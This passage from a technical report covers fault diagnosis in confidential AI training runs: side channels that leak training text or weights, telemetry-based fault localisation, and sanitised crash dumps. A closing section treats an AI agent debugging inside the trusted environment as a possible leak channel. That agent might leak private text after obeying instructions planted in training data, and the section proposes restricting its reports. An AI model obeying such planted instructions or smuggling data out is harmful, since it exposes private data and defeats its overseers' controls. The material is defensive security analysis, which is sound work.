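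AUC measures an attack's success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the target model had seen each text only once, as is common in large runs, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the 1-billion-parameter model it was 0.55. Repetition increased the risk. For a smaller model, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass through the data and 0.74 after two passes through half as much. Training 128 reference models would be impractical for a frontier model, and attacks that need less compute are weaker. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.54 for a simple attack on a medical model.

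An average loss over a whole batch reveals even less about any one text. The attack would be easier if the approved software let engineers submit their own text and see the loss, a natural feature for an evaluation tool. The laboratory could limit the number of queries or return only averages over many texts.

Records of which experts processed each token can reveal most of the text, so they should be protected as carefully as the training text itself. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder on 100 million tokens and recovered 91 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages from the choice of experts alone. Adding noise reduced the leak but didn't stop it. Per-expert statistics, which don't track individual tokens, were enough for the developers of Step 3.5 Flash to find oversized expert outputs.

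### Counters, power and traffic

Performance counters can reveal what kind of program is running. Zhang and colleagues ran 18 programs, ten of which trained small neural networks, on two to eight GPUs from 2016 and 2017. A spy program on the same machine read the NVLink counters and timed its own transfers, and a classifier used these measurements to guess which program was running. On Google's cloud, the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 98 percent with two GPUs and 85 percent with eight.

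The classifier could recognize only programs it had seen before, and the researchers left the recovery of layer settings for later work. *MoEcho* (2025) used counters on a newer GPU, an A6000, to measure how much work each expert in a language model did. These attacks support NVIDIA's decision to turn the counters off in confidential mode.

Power use is harder to hide, because anyone with access to the server can measure it from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The GPU ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the GPU's power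 use changes during the optimizer update.

Ordinary health readings can also reveal that hardware is being used for ML training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings taken once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp call the method reliable when the operator isn't trying to hide the training.

A data-centre operator usually knows that a customer is training a model, so these results reveal little. Recovering the weights would be far more serious. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights from neural networks running on the Jetson Nano and Orin Nano, small NVIDIA devices for robots and cameras, by comparing physical measurements with the signals that each possible weight should produce. The attacker has to know the inputs, and the experiments did not include a data-centre GPU running a large language model.

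Encryption hides the contents of network traffic but not its timing or volume. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses more than 160 statistics on the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets to identify which language model is answering. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack on AI assistants that used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of responses and identify the topic of 53 percent. Some services now pad their packets to hide these lengths.

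These attacks targeted finished models that were answering users. Training traffic is more repetitive and doesn't deliver text one token at a time, but its volume can reveal the size of the model. In one common method of summing gradients, each copy of the model sends about twice as much data as its gradients contain at every step. For 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 1.6 terabytes. An operator who measures this traffic and knows the method can estimate the number of parameters. The link between the processor and the GPU has a similar weakness. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* shows how to find the unencrypted description of the message queue by searching memory for a table that contains its own address.

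Only the traffic attacks have worked on large commercial models. Experiments with the other attacks used models much smaller than the trillion-parameter example, and their results may not carry over. For instance, larger batches mix more text together. Hayes and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the risk of membership inference.

| Signal | Tested on | What the attacker learned | How to limit the leak |
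|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient tensors | Language models up to 8 billion parameters | Much of the text in small batches | Export only the norm |
| Loss of individual texts | Language models up to 1 billion parameters | Whether a text was in the training data, with many errors | Export only batch averages |
| Expert choices for each token | Passages of 32 tokens | Most of the text | Export only totals per expert |
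| GPU counters and link timing | Small neural networks, on up to 8 older GPUs | Which known program was running | Keep counters off and don't share servers |
| Power | Language models up to 21 billion parameters, on one GPU | Whether the GPU was training a model | Restrict physical access |
| Encrypted traffic | Commercial AI services | Which model was answering, the topic and some of the text | Pad messages and send them on a fixed schedule |

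## Experiments that locate faults from machine telemetry alone

To restart a stalled run, engineers mainly need to know which machine to replace. If software inside the trusted environment can identify that machine from timings and traffic, it can export the machine's name and little else. Cloud companies and AI developers have tested several programs that identify faulty machines this way, mostly for hangs and slowdowns, which take the longest to diagnose. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *CCL-D* that hangs and slowdowns accounted for 35 percent of 91 interruptions on a 1,000-GPU cluster over three months, but 59 percent of diagnosis time.

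### Finding the machine that differs

In a large training job, every machine does nearly the same work, so their readings should rise and fall together. ByteDance's Minder system looks for the machine whose readings differ from the rest. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a job on 128 machines that ran slowly for 40 minutes because a link inside one machine had lost more than a third of its speed. The machine's network card could not pass on data fast enough, so its buffer filled and it sent a surge of requests for other machines to pause. Engineers from several teams spent the 40 minutes searching logs and settings, although the number of pause requests already singled out the machine.

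Minder works as follows:

1. Every machine reports its processor use, GPU use, memory use, network traffic and similar readings once a second.
2. Minder takes one type of reading at a time, and a small neural network removes the noise from each eight-second window.
3. Minder measures how far each machine's result is from every other machine's. The machine with the largest total distance becomes a suspect if that distance exceeds a threshold.
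4. If the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes, Minder raises an alert. If no machine does, Minder tries the next type of reading.

The developers tested Minder with a set of 150 faults from production jobs on 4 to more than 1,500 machines, and reserved the first three months of data for training its neural networks. Its precision was 90 percent, so about one alert in ten was wrong. It missed or misidentified about 12 percent of the faults. The set contains only faults for which engineers later confirmed the bad machine, so Minder may do worse on faults that are harder to diagnose.

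Deng and colleagues report a reaction time of 3.6 seconds for Minder, which covers only the processing time for one check. Minder runs a check about every eight minutes and needs four minutes of abnormal readings, so an alert may come roughly 4 to 12 minutes after the fault. A manual search would typically take much longer to find the machine.

In a confidential run, no single party would have all these readings. The operator's network equipment could count pause requests, while software in the virtual machine would read GPU use. Minder also uses NVLink traffic, which may be unavailable if it is read from a hardware counter that confidential mode turns off.

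### An example with eight ranks

In some hangs, all the machines go idle almost at once and their health readings look alike, but the order of the collectives can still identify the failed rank.

Suppose eight ranks hold four copies of a model, with each copy split between two ranks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. In each step, the two ranks in a pair first exchange results ("pair"). Ranks that hold the same half of the model then sum their gradients ("sum"), with the even ranks in one group and the odd ranks in another. The job hangs at about step 41, and the ranks have these records:

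| Rank | Last collective started | Last collective finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pair 42 | Sum 41 |
| 1 | Sum 41 | Pair 41 |
| 2 | Pair 42 | Sum 41 |
| 3 | Sum 41 | Pair 41 |
| 4 | Pair 42 | Sum 41 |
| 5 | Pair 41 | Pair 41 |
| 6 | Pair 42 | Sum 41 |
| 7 | Sum 41 | Pair 41 |

The even ranks have started pair 42 and are waiting for their odd-numbered partners. Ranks 1, 3 and 7 are waiting in sum 41, which needs all four odd ranks, but rank 5 has not started it. Rank 5 has finished everything it started, so it isn't waiting for any other rank. The hang therefore began at rank 5, even though it is the only rank not stuck in a collective. Meta's Fault Analyzer follows the same kind of chain across thousands of ranks.

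The table contains no tensor values, and approved software could reduce it to the single message "rank 5 never started sum 41." An engineer would still have to find out whether the cause was a dead GPU, a stuck data loader or an error in the code.

Now suppose that rank 5 did start sum 41, and then its network card failed. All four odd ranks would have the same entries, with sum 41 started and pair 41 finished. The table would narrow the search to those four ranks but no further. To tell them apart, an engineer would need to know how far each rank got within the collective.

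### Counting sends and receives

CCL-D, a tool used at the Chinese company Ant Group, records this progress. A collective consists of many small sends and receives, and CCL-D modifies the communication library so that each rank counts its own. If a collective lasts longer than five minutes, CCL-D treats it as hung and applies three rules:

1. If a rank has not entered the collective, that rank is at fault.
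2. If every rank has entered but some are not stuck, those ranks ran a different operation from the others and are at fault.
3. If every rank is stuck, the hardware is probably to blame, and the rank with the fewest sends and receives is at fault.

With the broken network card, rank 5 might have completed 57 sends and the other odd ranks 58 to 60. The counts differ only slightly because each rank must receive data before passing it on.

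For a slow collective, CCL-D compares the shortest and longest times that any rank spent in it, T_min and T_max, with a normal time, T_base, which it learns early in the run:

P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

Suppose a collective normally takes 10 milliseconds and now takes up to 50. If one rank arrives late because its computation is slow, it may spend only 12 milliseconds in the collective, while the others spend longer waiting for it. P is then (50 − 12)/(50 − 10), or 0.95, and CCL-D flags the rank with the shortest time. If the network is slow, even the shortest time may be 48 milliseconds. P is then (50 − 48)/(50 − 10), or 0.05, and CCL-D flags the rank that sends data most slowly. CCL-D runs this test only when a collective takes about four times as long as normal, so it can miss a slightly slow machine.

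The researchers injected faults into jobs on 16 GPUs, using methods such as freezing processes, disabling network cards and throttling GPUs. CCL-D located the faulty rank for all six types of hang and slowdown they defined. NVIDIA's RAS did so for only one type, in which a rank never enters the collective.

CCL-D also ran on production jobs with up to 4,000 GPUs. In the month before its introduction, engineers located eight faults by hand, taking 47 hours on average for a hang and 74 for a slowdown. In a month of use, CCL-D located 28 faults, taking six minutes for a hang and two for a slowdown. Five of the six minutes are the waiting period before it treats a collective as hung. The comparison is rough because the two months had different faults, and only 3 of the 36 cases came from jobs with more than 2,048 GPUs. The paper doesn't report how often CCL-D identified a healthy rank as faulty.

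Mycroft, which Deng and colleagues built at ByteDance, follows the data through each network connection. About every tenth of a second, it records how many pieces of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent, and how many transfers are complete. Gaps between these totals point to the part that failed:

- If the GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, the card is the likely cause, or the receiver isn't ready.
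- If the card has sent more than has arrived, the network or the receiver is the likely cause.
- If all three totals are equal but the collective is unfinished, the GPU is the likely cause.

A stall spreads through the whole job in less than a second, so Mycroft can watch for trouble by checking at most ten ranks every ten seconds. If none of their collectives has finished, or if throughput has halved, it fetches the records of the affected group and looks for the rank that has made the least progress.

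Mycroft located all seven types of injected fault in a test on 32 A100 GPUs. Its developers also tried Nsight Systems on two of the fault types, a disabled network card and one with limited bandwidth. Nsight's traces looked the same for every GPU, so they did not reveal the faulty machine. Confidential mode turns off Nsight's GPU tracing, but losing it would matter little for faults like these.

In November and December 2024, Mycroft detected 13,221 interruptions in ByteDance's production jobs. It analysed the causes of 1,253 of them and narrowed 705 of those to a single network connection. ByteDance could not establish the true cause of every interruption, so nobody knows how many of these diagnoses were correct. Mycroft relies on py-spy and Flight Recorder for problems outside the communication library, such as a stuck data loader.

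A job on 10,000 GPUs produces about 3 terabytes of Mycroft records a day, which ByteDance uploads to a database. A channel that size could export a trillion-parameter model, at 4 bits per weight, six times a day. In a confidential run, the records would therefore have to be analyzed inside the trusted environment, and only the rank and the suspected component could leave it.

### Comparing ranks that should behave alike

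Wang's SCOUT uses the same majority vote for hangs and slow ranks as for silent data corruption. In the eight-rank example, the odd ranks hold the same part of the model. Three have reached sum 41 and rank 5 has not, so the majority shows that rank 5 should have reached it too.

Just before a rank enters a collective, it writes its step number and a short description of the operation to memory that a separate observer program on the processor can read. The observers have their own network channel, so they can still compare records when the training processes are stuck. If one rank's record differs, SCOUT treats the cause as a software error on that rank and suggests restarting on the same machines. If all the records match, it recommends testing the hardware before anyone replaces a machine.

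SCOUT has matching ranks repeat calculations, and it times those calculations to find slow ranks. This test requires the live weights but yields only times. SCOUT times communication separately because one slow rank delays its whole group. If two slow groups share a single rank, the machine running that rank is the likely cause.

Wang tested SCOUT only with faults created in software, on at most 16 A100s. SCOUT passed all 150 tests of hangs and stalled input, and it identified the right rank in all three tests of slow computation. When Wang delayed communication on one rank, SCOUT identified the pair containing that rank but not the rank itself.

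### Providers that can't see inside the job

Cloud providers already diagnose training jobs that they aren't supposed to inspect. Their customers often don't share their code, settings or performance data. This arrangement is close to host exclusion, except that the customers rely on the provider's promise not to look rather than on hardware that prevents it.

*Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Aegis, a system Alibaba Cloud built for such jobs. According to wuql20, in *[Paper Notes] Evolution of Aegis*, a reader's summary of the paper, Aegis was meant to isolate a bad device quickly without touching the customer's code and to leave deeper investigation for later. The first version relied on logs and, when those were not enough, on tests of machines taken out of service. The second version added recording to the communication library. Deng and colleagues write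 that these records cover the order, duration and speed of requests to the network card, which show whether the card works but not exactly how a fault spreads between GPUs.

According to the summary, Aegis reduced the idle time lost to diagnosis by more than 97 percent and the number of restarts by 84 percent. Aegis also prevents some failures by testing machines before customers receive them, so these figures don't show how often it identifies the faulty machine. Under host exclusion, Alibaba could still read its switches, but its communication library would run inside the customer's virtual machine. The customer would have to approve the library as part of the attested software and agree to send out the library's records.

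LLMPrism, from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, needs no software on the customer's machines. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, use records that network switches already collect: the sender, receiver, start time, duration and size of each flow of data. From these records, LLMPrism reconstructs the training job in four steps:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that use exactly the same servers. Each resulting group is one job.
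2. It works out why each pair of GPUs communicates. GPUs that hold successive layers of the model send each other messages of one fixed size. GPUs that sum gradients send larger volumes in messages of varying sizes.
3. It uses the burst of gradient traffic at the end of each step to mark where one step stops and the next begins, which gives a timeline for every GPU.
4. It looks for unusually long steps, slow groups and slow switches, and flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average.

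LLMPrism correctly identified 19 separate jobs from one minute of traffic on a 2,880-GPU cluster. In five 1,024-GPU jobs, it classified every communicating pair correctly, again from one minute of data. Its timeline for a 1,024-GPU job had an error within 0.3 percent when compared with the job's own logs and PyTorch profiler traces. These tests used internal jobs whose settings the researchers could check.

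The evidence that LLMPrism finds faults is weaker. In one production case, average bandwidth at some switches fell to between 30 and 60 gigabits per second, from the usual 100 to 180, and LLMPrism alerted the engineers. Jiang and colleagues write that engineers confirmed most of its alerts about slow jobs, but they don't report its precision or estimate how many faults it missed. The switches also don't record traffic between GPUs in the same server.

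An operator can use the same method to learn what a customer wants to hide. Jiang and colleagues list the number of machines and the way the model is split among them as details that customers keep private. LLMPrism recovers the number of machines, much of how the model is split, and the length of every training step. Encrypting the traffic would not prevent this. Strict limits on telemetry would not prevent it either, because these records come from the operator's own switches and don't pass through any export channel that the laboratory controls. Padding messages and sending them on a fixed schedule would hide the patterns, but it would also stop the operator from using them to find a congested switch.

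Providers can learn more by profiling the job itself. *EROICA* (2026) profiles the functions that a training job runs, and reports a 97.5 percent success rate in diagnosing performance problems on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs. In confidential mode, the GPU part of such a profile would probably be missing.

### Reading the registers of a stuck GPU

Ant Group's Flare examines the GPUs directly after a job has hung. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages, the first of which compares call stacks, as ByteRobust does, to find a rank that has stopped somewhere different from the rest.

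If all the ranks are stuck in the same communication function, Flare attaches NVIDIA's debugger, cuda-gdb, to each process. Flare then reads the GPU registers (small storage slots inside the cores) that hold the current step of the data transfer. The connection with the lowest step number is the likely point of failure. Flare examines all the GPUs in parallel, which took between 29 seconds and about five minutes on 16 A100s. The usual alternative is to stop the job and test every communication group, which can take more than half an hour on a thousand GPUs.

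This second stage cannot run in full confidential mode, because cuda-gdb works only in DevTools mode and switching to that mode after a hang would erase the evidence.

Call stacks were enough to diagnose 74 of the 127 errors in a table of Flare's diagnoses at Ant Group. The other 53 were network errors that required reading registers with a debugger. A confidential run would not allow this, but diagnosis might still be possible because CCL-D and Mycroft record progress counts similar to those in the registers during training, without a debugger. A laboratory would have to build those counters into its communication library before the run started.

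Flare also looks for slowdowns caused by engineers' code changes. Among 113 jobs submitted in one week, it found nine and raised two false alarms. In an earlier case, a developer had left a timer on, and turning it off made the job 2.66 percent more efficient.

### How the tests compare

| System | Accuracy test | Result | Time to locate a fault | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder | 150 production faults | 90% precision, 88% recall | About 4 to 12 minutes | None reported; runs on a separate server |
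| CCL-D | Injected faults, 16 GPUs | All six types located | 6 minutes for hangs, 2 for slowdowns | Less than 1% |
| Mycroft | Injected faults, 32 GPUs | All seven types located | Up to 13 seconds | 0.3% |
| SCOUT | Injected faults, up to 16 GPUs | All 150 hang and input tests passed | Not reported | 0.3% in one estimate, not measured |
| LLMPrism | Known jobs, up to 2,880 GPUs | Timeline error within 0.3% | Not reported | Near zero |
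| Flare (register stage) | Suspended GPU, 16 GPUs | Suspended GPU located | 0.5 to 5 minutes | 0.4% |

Minder is the only system in the table with published precision and recall on production faults, and its scores are the lowest. The perfect scores come from faults that researchers injected on small clusters. Injected faults usually have one cause and a known start time, whereas real faults may come and go or affect several GPUs at once. Scores on a new cluster would probably be closer to Minder's 90 percent than to 100. An operator with spare machines can tolerate an occasional error.

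### Untested in confidential mode

None of these papers reports a test in confidential mode. The fault-injection experiments in Mycroft, SCOUT and Flare used A100s, which predate the H100 and its confidential mode.

Encryption changes normal timings, which would affect some methods more than others. Minder and SCOUT compare machines with one another, so a delay that affects all machines equally should make little difference. CCL-D sets its baseline for normal timing during the run, so it should also adapt to a constant delay. A pause while one GPU replaces its encryption key is harder to handle because it affects a single rank and recurs. CCL-D ignores brief slowdowns unless they repeat, so it might eventually flag a healthy GPU as faulty because of these pauses.

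Flare's test for slow code would need new reference data in confidential mode. The test measures how long each GPU operation waits between launch and start. In a healthy job the program runs well ahead of the GPU, so these waits are long, and Flare flags unusually short ones. Confidential mode slows every launch, which could shorten the waits even in a healthy job. Flare also times GPU operations with CUDA events, which are inaccurate in confidential mode.

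CCL-D's counters may cause problems in confidential mode. The GPU writes them directly into the processor's memory, where another program reads them as often as every millisecond. In confidential mode, these small, frequent updates might have to pass through the encrypted staging buffer, which could raise CCL-D's overhead above 1 percent. If the counters went through unencrypted shared memory instead, the host could read them and follow the progress of every collective. Engineers could find out whether either problem occurs by repeating the 16-GPU experiment with a public model, once with confidential mode on and once with it off.

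Better timing data would not reveal most numerical faults. A GPU that returns wrong numbers at normal speed enters and leaves every collective on time, so Minder, CCL-D, Mycroft and LLMPrism would not flag it. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a paper from ByteDance, reports 18 incidents of such faults, known as silent data corruption, in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

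## Experiments that keep the diagnosis inside the trusted environment

Timing records rarely reveal wrong numbers or damaged training text. Finding such faults requires reading the plaintext, but software inside the trusted environment can do this and send out a short or cleaned result. SCOUT, for example, compares tensors and reports only a rank. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on desktop programs, rented servers and phone data, so its value for a large training run is partly guesswork.

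### Crash reports without the user's data

Software companies have long collected crash reports from their customers' computers, and these reports often contain private data. In *Crashing Privacy*, Satvat and Saxena (2018) examined leaked reports from a web browser and found passwords and session tokens, which keep a user logged in. *Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) cites totals of 600 passwords and 20,000 tokens.

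One remedy is to send the developers a different input that causes the same crash. Castro, Costa and Martin, in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*, described a way to do this in 2008:

1. The user's computer keeps a log of the program's inputs.
2. After a crash, it replays the log and records every instruction that the program executes.
3. From this record, it works out the path conditions, which are the requirements an input must meet for the program to take the same route to the crash.
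4. A solver computes a new input that meets those requirements and is otherwise unrelated to the original.

The researchers also calculate that the new input reveals −log₂(α) bits about the original, where α is the fraction of all inputs of the same length that meet the path conditions.

In their example, a web server crashes because a customer's request contains an address that is too long. The standard Windows crash report included the customer's credit card number. The substitute request consisted of the word GET, a space and 21 zero bytes. It revealed 32.2 bits about the original request, 32 of them from the four fixed characters. Each of the other bytes could have had any but two of the 256 possible values, so together they revealed only about 0.2 bits.

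Castro and colleagues tested a prototype on crashes in five real programs, although they had not yet built the logging for step 1. One crash involved a confidential Microsoft Word document. Microsoft's text-recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original document but only three formatting labels from the substitute. The computer produced each report in less than 100 seconds.

This method would work poorly for numerical faults in training. The prototype's solver could not handle floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of the work in training. If a path condition involved such arithmetic, the prototype copied the relevant bytes from the original input. The main difficulty would remain even with a better solver, because a matrix multiplication executes the same instructions whatever numbers it is given. A substitute batch could therefore follow the same path as the real one and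 still produce a normal loss. The method is better suited to a crash in the data loader, where a malformed document can send the program down the wrong branch.

Later researchers tried to make the substitute input reveal less. According to Ding and colleagues, Camouflage prevents the substitute from sharing bytes with the original, while REAP and ReSPA search for other paths through the program that lead to the same crash but put fewer constraints on the input. Many of these tools need heavy computation, and in 2020 Ding and colleagues had not seen any company use a system for removing private data from crash reports.

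Their own tool, Desensitization, scans a crash dump for data that developers commonly use to diagnose crashes and attacks, and sets the rest, which is most of the dump, to zero. The data it keeps includes pointers (values that give the location of other data), the records that track memory allocation, and fragments that look like part of an attack.

The researchers ran the tool on 13,390 crash reports from five programs. It erased 80.9 percent of the non-zero bytes in full dumps and 49 percent in the smaller dumps that contain mainly call stacks. Two services that group crash reports by likely cause gave the same results for the reports before and after cleaning. Some text survived because the tool misclassified it as part of an attack.

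The tool handles ordinary Linux programs, not GPU memory. Its rule would erase nearly all the weights in a training dump because few of them look like pointers. Engineers would still have the call stack and could see where the program crashed, but they would lose the numbers they need to investigate a loss spike.

Malicious code could still get weights past the tool by disguising them as pointers. In a program with 180 gigabytes of memory, an 8-byte pointer can refer to any of 180 billion locations, so it can carry about 37 bits of stolen data. More than half of a dump full of such pointers could be stolen data, so even a cleaned dump needs a size limit.

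### Inspecting a confidential virtual machine from within

Owners of confidential virtual machines sometimes need to inspect them for intruders. An intruder who controls the operating system can make any tool that runs on it report false results, and the host can't inspect the machine from outside.

Schwarz and Rossow (2024), in *00SEVen*, put the inspection software inside the virtual machine but out of the operating system's reach. AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels, and 00SEVen uses them as follows:

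1. When the machine starts, a small agent takes the highest level and the operating system runs one level below, where it can't read or alter the agent.
2. The owner connects to the agent through an encrypted channel and checks its attestation.
3. The agent pauses the operating system and locks its saved processor state, so that the host can't restart it during the inspection.
4. The agent sends the owner the memory and register contents that the owner requests, then lets the operating system continue.

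The researchers tested 00SEVen on four rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide in the operating system. Detecting each one took between 131 and 282 milliseconds when the owner's software ran on another server. When idle, the agent doesn't slow the machine.

A laboratory that only wants to exclude the data-centre operator could use 00SEVen to examine a machine whose operating system has frozen or no longer seems trustworthy. 00SEVen does not protect against the laboratory's own staff, because it sends them whatever memory they ask for. If staff were also excluded, the approved software would have to run a fixed set of checks and export only the results. One existing check, which tests whether the operating system's table of basic functions still points to genuine code, would suit this arrangement because its result can be a yes or no.

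Uesugi and Kourai's eBPFmonitor, described in *Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF*, comes closer to this arrangement. The monitoring software runs in a second confidential virtual machine and sends small programs to an agent in the monitored one. Each program collects the data for one check and returns it in a single batch, which made monitoring three to seven times faster than with an earlier system that requested data piece by piece. If the second machine exported only alerts, nobody would need to see the memory contents.

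Before running one of these small programs, Linux checks it for safety problems such as illegal instructions and endless loops, but not for whether it collects secrets. A laboratory that denied its staff access to plaintext would have to approve every program separately. Otherwise, engineers could copy out whatever they wanted using a program presented as a diagnostic check.

Researchers have also adapted the idea to Intel and Arm processors. *TETD* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the inspection software on Intel processors its own virtual processor and memory, separate from the operating system's. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) moves the inspection software into the trusted monitor that manages Arm's confidential virtual machines.

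| System | Processor | Where the inspection software runs | What could defeat it | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00SEVen | AMD | Highest privilege level of the virtual machine | A host that helps the intruder | Detected four rootkits |
| eBPFmonitor | AMD | Agent in the virtual machine, analysis in a second one | An intruder who controls the operating system's kernel | Three to seven times faster than an earlier system |
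| TETD | Intel | Separate processor and memory inside the virtual machine | A host that helps the intruder | Slowed the machine by 0.1 to 6.8 percent |
| RealmEye | Arm | Trusted monitor | A flaw in the monitor | Detected two tricks of one rootkit, in a simulator |

A host can warn an intruder of an inspection, which gives the intruder time to remove the evidence. 00SEVen can't fully prevent this because the host controls when the agent runs. RealmEye's monitor can start inspections at times that the host can't predict, but this requires every confidential virtual machine on the server to rely on a larger monitor.

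These systems read processor registers and the virtual machine's memory. Reading weights and gradients in GPU memory would require another method, probably through the GPU's driver. The GPU could also keep running queued work while the operating system was paused, so the contents of its memory might not match the rest of the snapshot.

The operator's maintenance tools can also run inside the virtual machine. *CPC* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2024) did this for live migration, which transfers a running virtual machine to another server. Its AMD prototype was up to 138 times faster than existing approaches. Live migration could move work off a failing server without exposing that work to the operator, but migrating a training job would also require transferring the GPU's memory.

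### Debugging data that nobody may read

Google's engineers faced a form of staff exclusion when they trained models on data that stayed on people's phones. They could collect model updates and statistics, but could not look at a single example. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, proposed that engineers look at artificial examples instead:

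1. The engineer writes a rule that selects the data she would normally inspect, such as words that the main model doesn't recognize.
2. The phones train a second model to generate similar data, with differential privacy to limit what it can learn about any one user.
3. The engineer reads samples from the second model.

To test this, the researchers introduced a bug into the code that prepares text for a model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. The bug sometimes joined the first two words of a sentence, so that "Good day to you" began with the single word "Good day". The main model did not recognize these joined words, so the share of unknown words rose. An engineer would have noticed the rise but not known its cause.

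The researchers used public posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, in place of private messages. They trained a second model to generate unknown words, one character at a time. Its five most likely words were:

| Without the bug | With the bug, at a rate of 10 percent |
|---|---|
| regex | i have |
| jsfiddle | i am |
| xcode | regex |
| divs | you can |
| stackoverflow | if you |

With the bug, seven of the ten most likely words were joined pairs, which makes the cause fairly obvious.

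*GS-WGAN* (2020) repeats another of Augenstein and colleagues' tests with a different generator. In this test, a bug makes some devices swap light and dark in images of handwritten characters. The researchers trained one generator on images from devices suspected of having the bug and another on images from normal devices. The two sets of generated images clearly differed, even though only some of the suspected devices had the bug.

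The privacy budget is the total ε and δ that the engineers will allow. In Augenstein and colleagues' method, the guarantee covers everything a user contributed, not just one sentence. Each new question requires a new generator, which uses up more of the budget.

*GS-WGAN* sets δ at 0.00115 for the experiment with devices. Even with ε at zero, a program could satisfy that δ while publishing each participant's data outright with a probability of 1 in 870, a risk few hospitals would accept for their patients' records.

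A differentially private generator might have helped find the repeated passages behind loss spikes in the OLMo series. Many documents contained such repeats, so a generator trained on the batches where spikes occurred would probably have produced them too. The generator would have been less useful for JetBrains' low-variety sequences, since differential privacy is supposed to hide them if a batch contains only one or two. The method can reveal a fault that affects many contributors but not one caused by a single strange document.

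### Reproducing a fault with substitutes

Engineers can also reproduce a confidential run's fault elsewhere instead of inspecting the run itself. They run the same training code on an unprotected cluster with random weights and public text, keeping the tensor sizes and each rank's sequence of collectives the same. Many crashes and hangs depend only on these properties. ByteDance reproduced one such hang in a test with GPT-2. The laboratory's staff can see the code during the test, but the trained weights and private text stay inside the trusted environment.

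However, random weights behave differently from trained ones. In a new mixture-of-experts model, the router usually spreads tokens fairly evenly, but it can later overload one expert, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra. If that overload caused an out-of-memory crash, a test with random weights would probably not reproduce it. Approved software could export the number of tokens each expert received, and engineers could then force the same distribution in their test.

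Some faults are harder to reproduce because they depend on exact values, as the summation bug in GPT-4.5's training did. Others appear only in a long run or on a large cluster. Engineers starting from random weights would have to repeat most of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training to recreate its second divergence. Lablup's storage bottleneck did not show up in small tests. A full-size test would need thousands of GPUs that could otherwise be training the model.

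Before building a test outside the trusted environment, engineers could use approved software to try the substitutes inside it. The software would rerun the failing step from a checkpoint twice, once with the real weights and public text, and once with random weights and the real text. For each rerun, it would report only whether the fault recurred. From those two bits, engineers would learn whether public text or random weights were enough to reproduce the fault. If the fault recurred in neither rerun, they would have to keep investigating inside the trusted environment.

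### Language models as operators

A fixed program can only run tests that someone has written, but a language model could read the logs and data as an engineer would and choose what to examine next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used Codex, a coding agent that can write and run programs on its own, "to monitor and debug the training run for this release". It also reports that early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex helped debug that model's own training.

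Besides working on infrastructure faults, Codex tracked patterns over the course of training and proposed fixes. It also built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones, so people were still examining the model themselves. OpenAI doesn't report how many faults Codex found or how often it was wrong. It also doesn't say whether Codex read training text or weights, or whether it could apply a fix without a person's approval. The announcement shows that a leading laboratory found an agent useful for this work in February 2026, but not that an agent could have done it alone.

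An agent inside a trusted environment could read a suspicious batch that staff aren't allowed to see, or test a function that nobody had suspected, such as PyTorch's basic summation. ByteRobust's fixed sequence of checks and restarts can't do either. The agent itself would also have to run in a trusted environment, because sending tensors or private text to an ordinary AI service would expose them.

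The agent's report would then be a way for data to leave the trusted environment. In one sentence, the agent can quote a patient's record or explain a secret training method, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in the training text. The laboratory could reduce this risk by making the agent fill in a form with fixed choices. A form with 20 causes, 10,000 ranks and 1,000 checkpoints to choose from has 200 million possible answers, so it carries less than 28 bits. That is enough to order a restart or replace a machine, but not to describe an unfamiliar bug.

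Code fixes are harder to restrict. An agent that has read the plaintext would write the fix, and people would have to see it before adding it to the approved software. They could check the code for hidden data and obvious mistakes, but they could not examine the evidence that led the agent to write it.

An agent can therefore inspect the plaintext in place of staff, but the laboratory then has to trust the agent's judgement and control what it reports. Attestation can prove which agent is running, but not that its diagnosis is correct. Staff can test some diagnoses experimentally, for example by restarting from a checkpoint with and without the proposed fix and comparing the loss curves. They could also use a simple, separately approved program to check a specific finding, such as repeated text in a batch. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to verify because there is no specific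 finding to test.

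## Deployed confidential services and how their operators cope

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services that process private messages, photos and other personal data on servers that no engineer can log in to, and the companies still have to keep those servers working. Nearly all of these services run models that are already trained. The few deployed systems that use a trusted execution environment (TEE) for training either fit on one machine or leave the weights readable.

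### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

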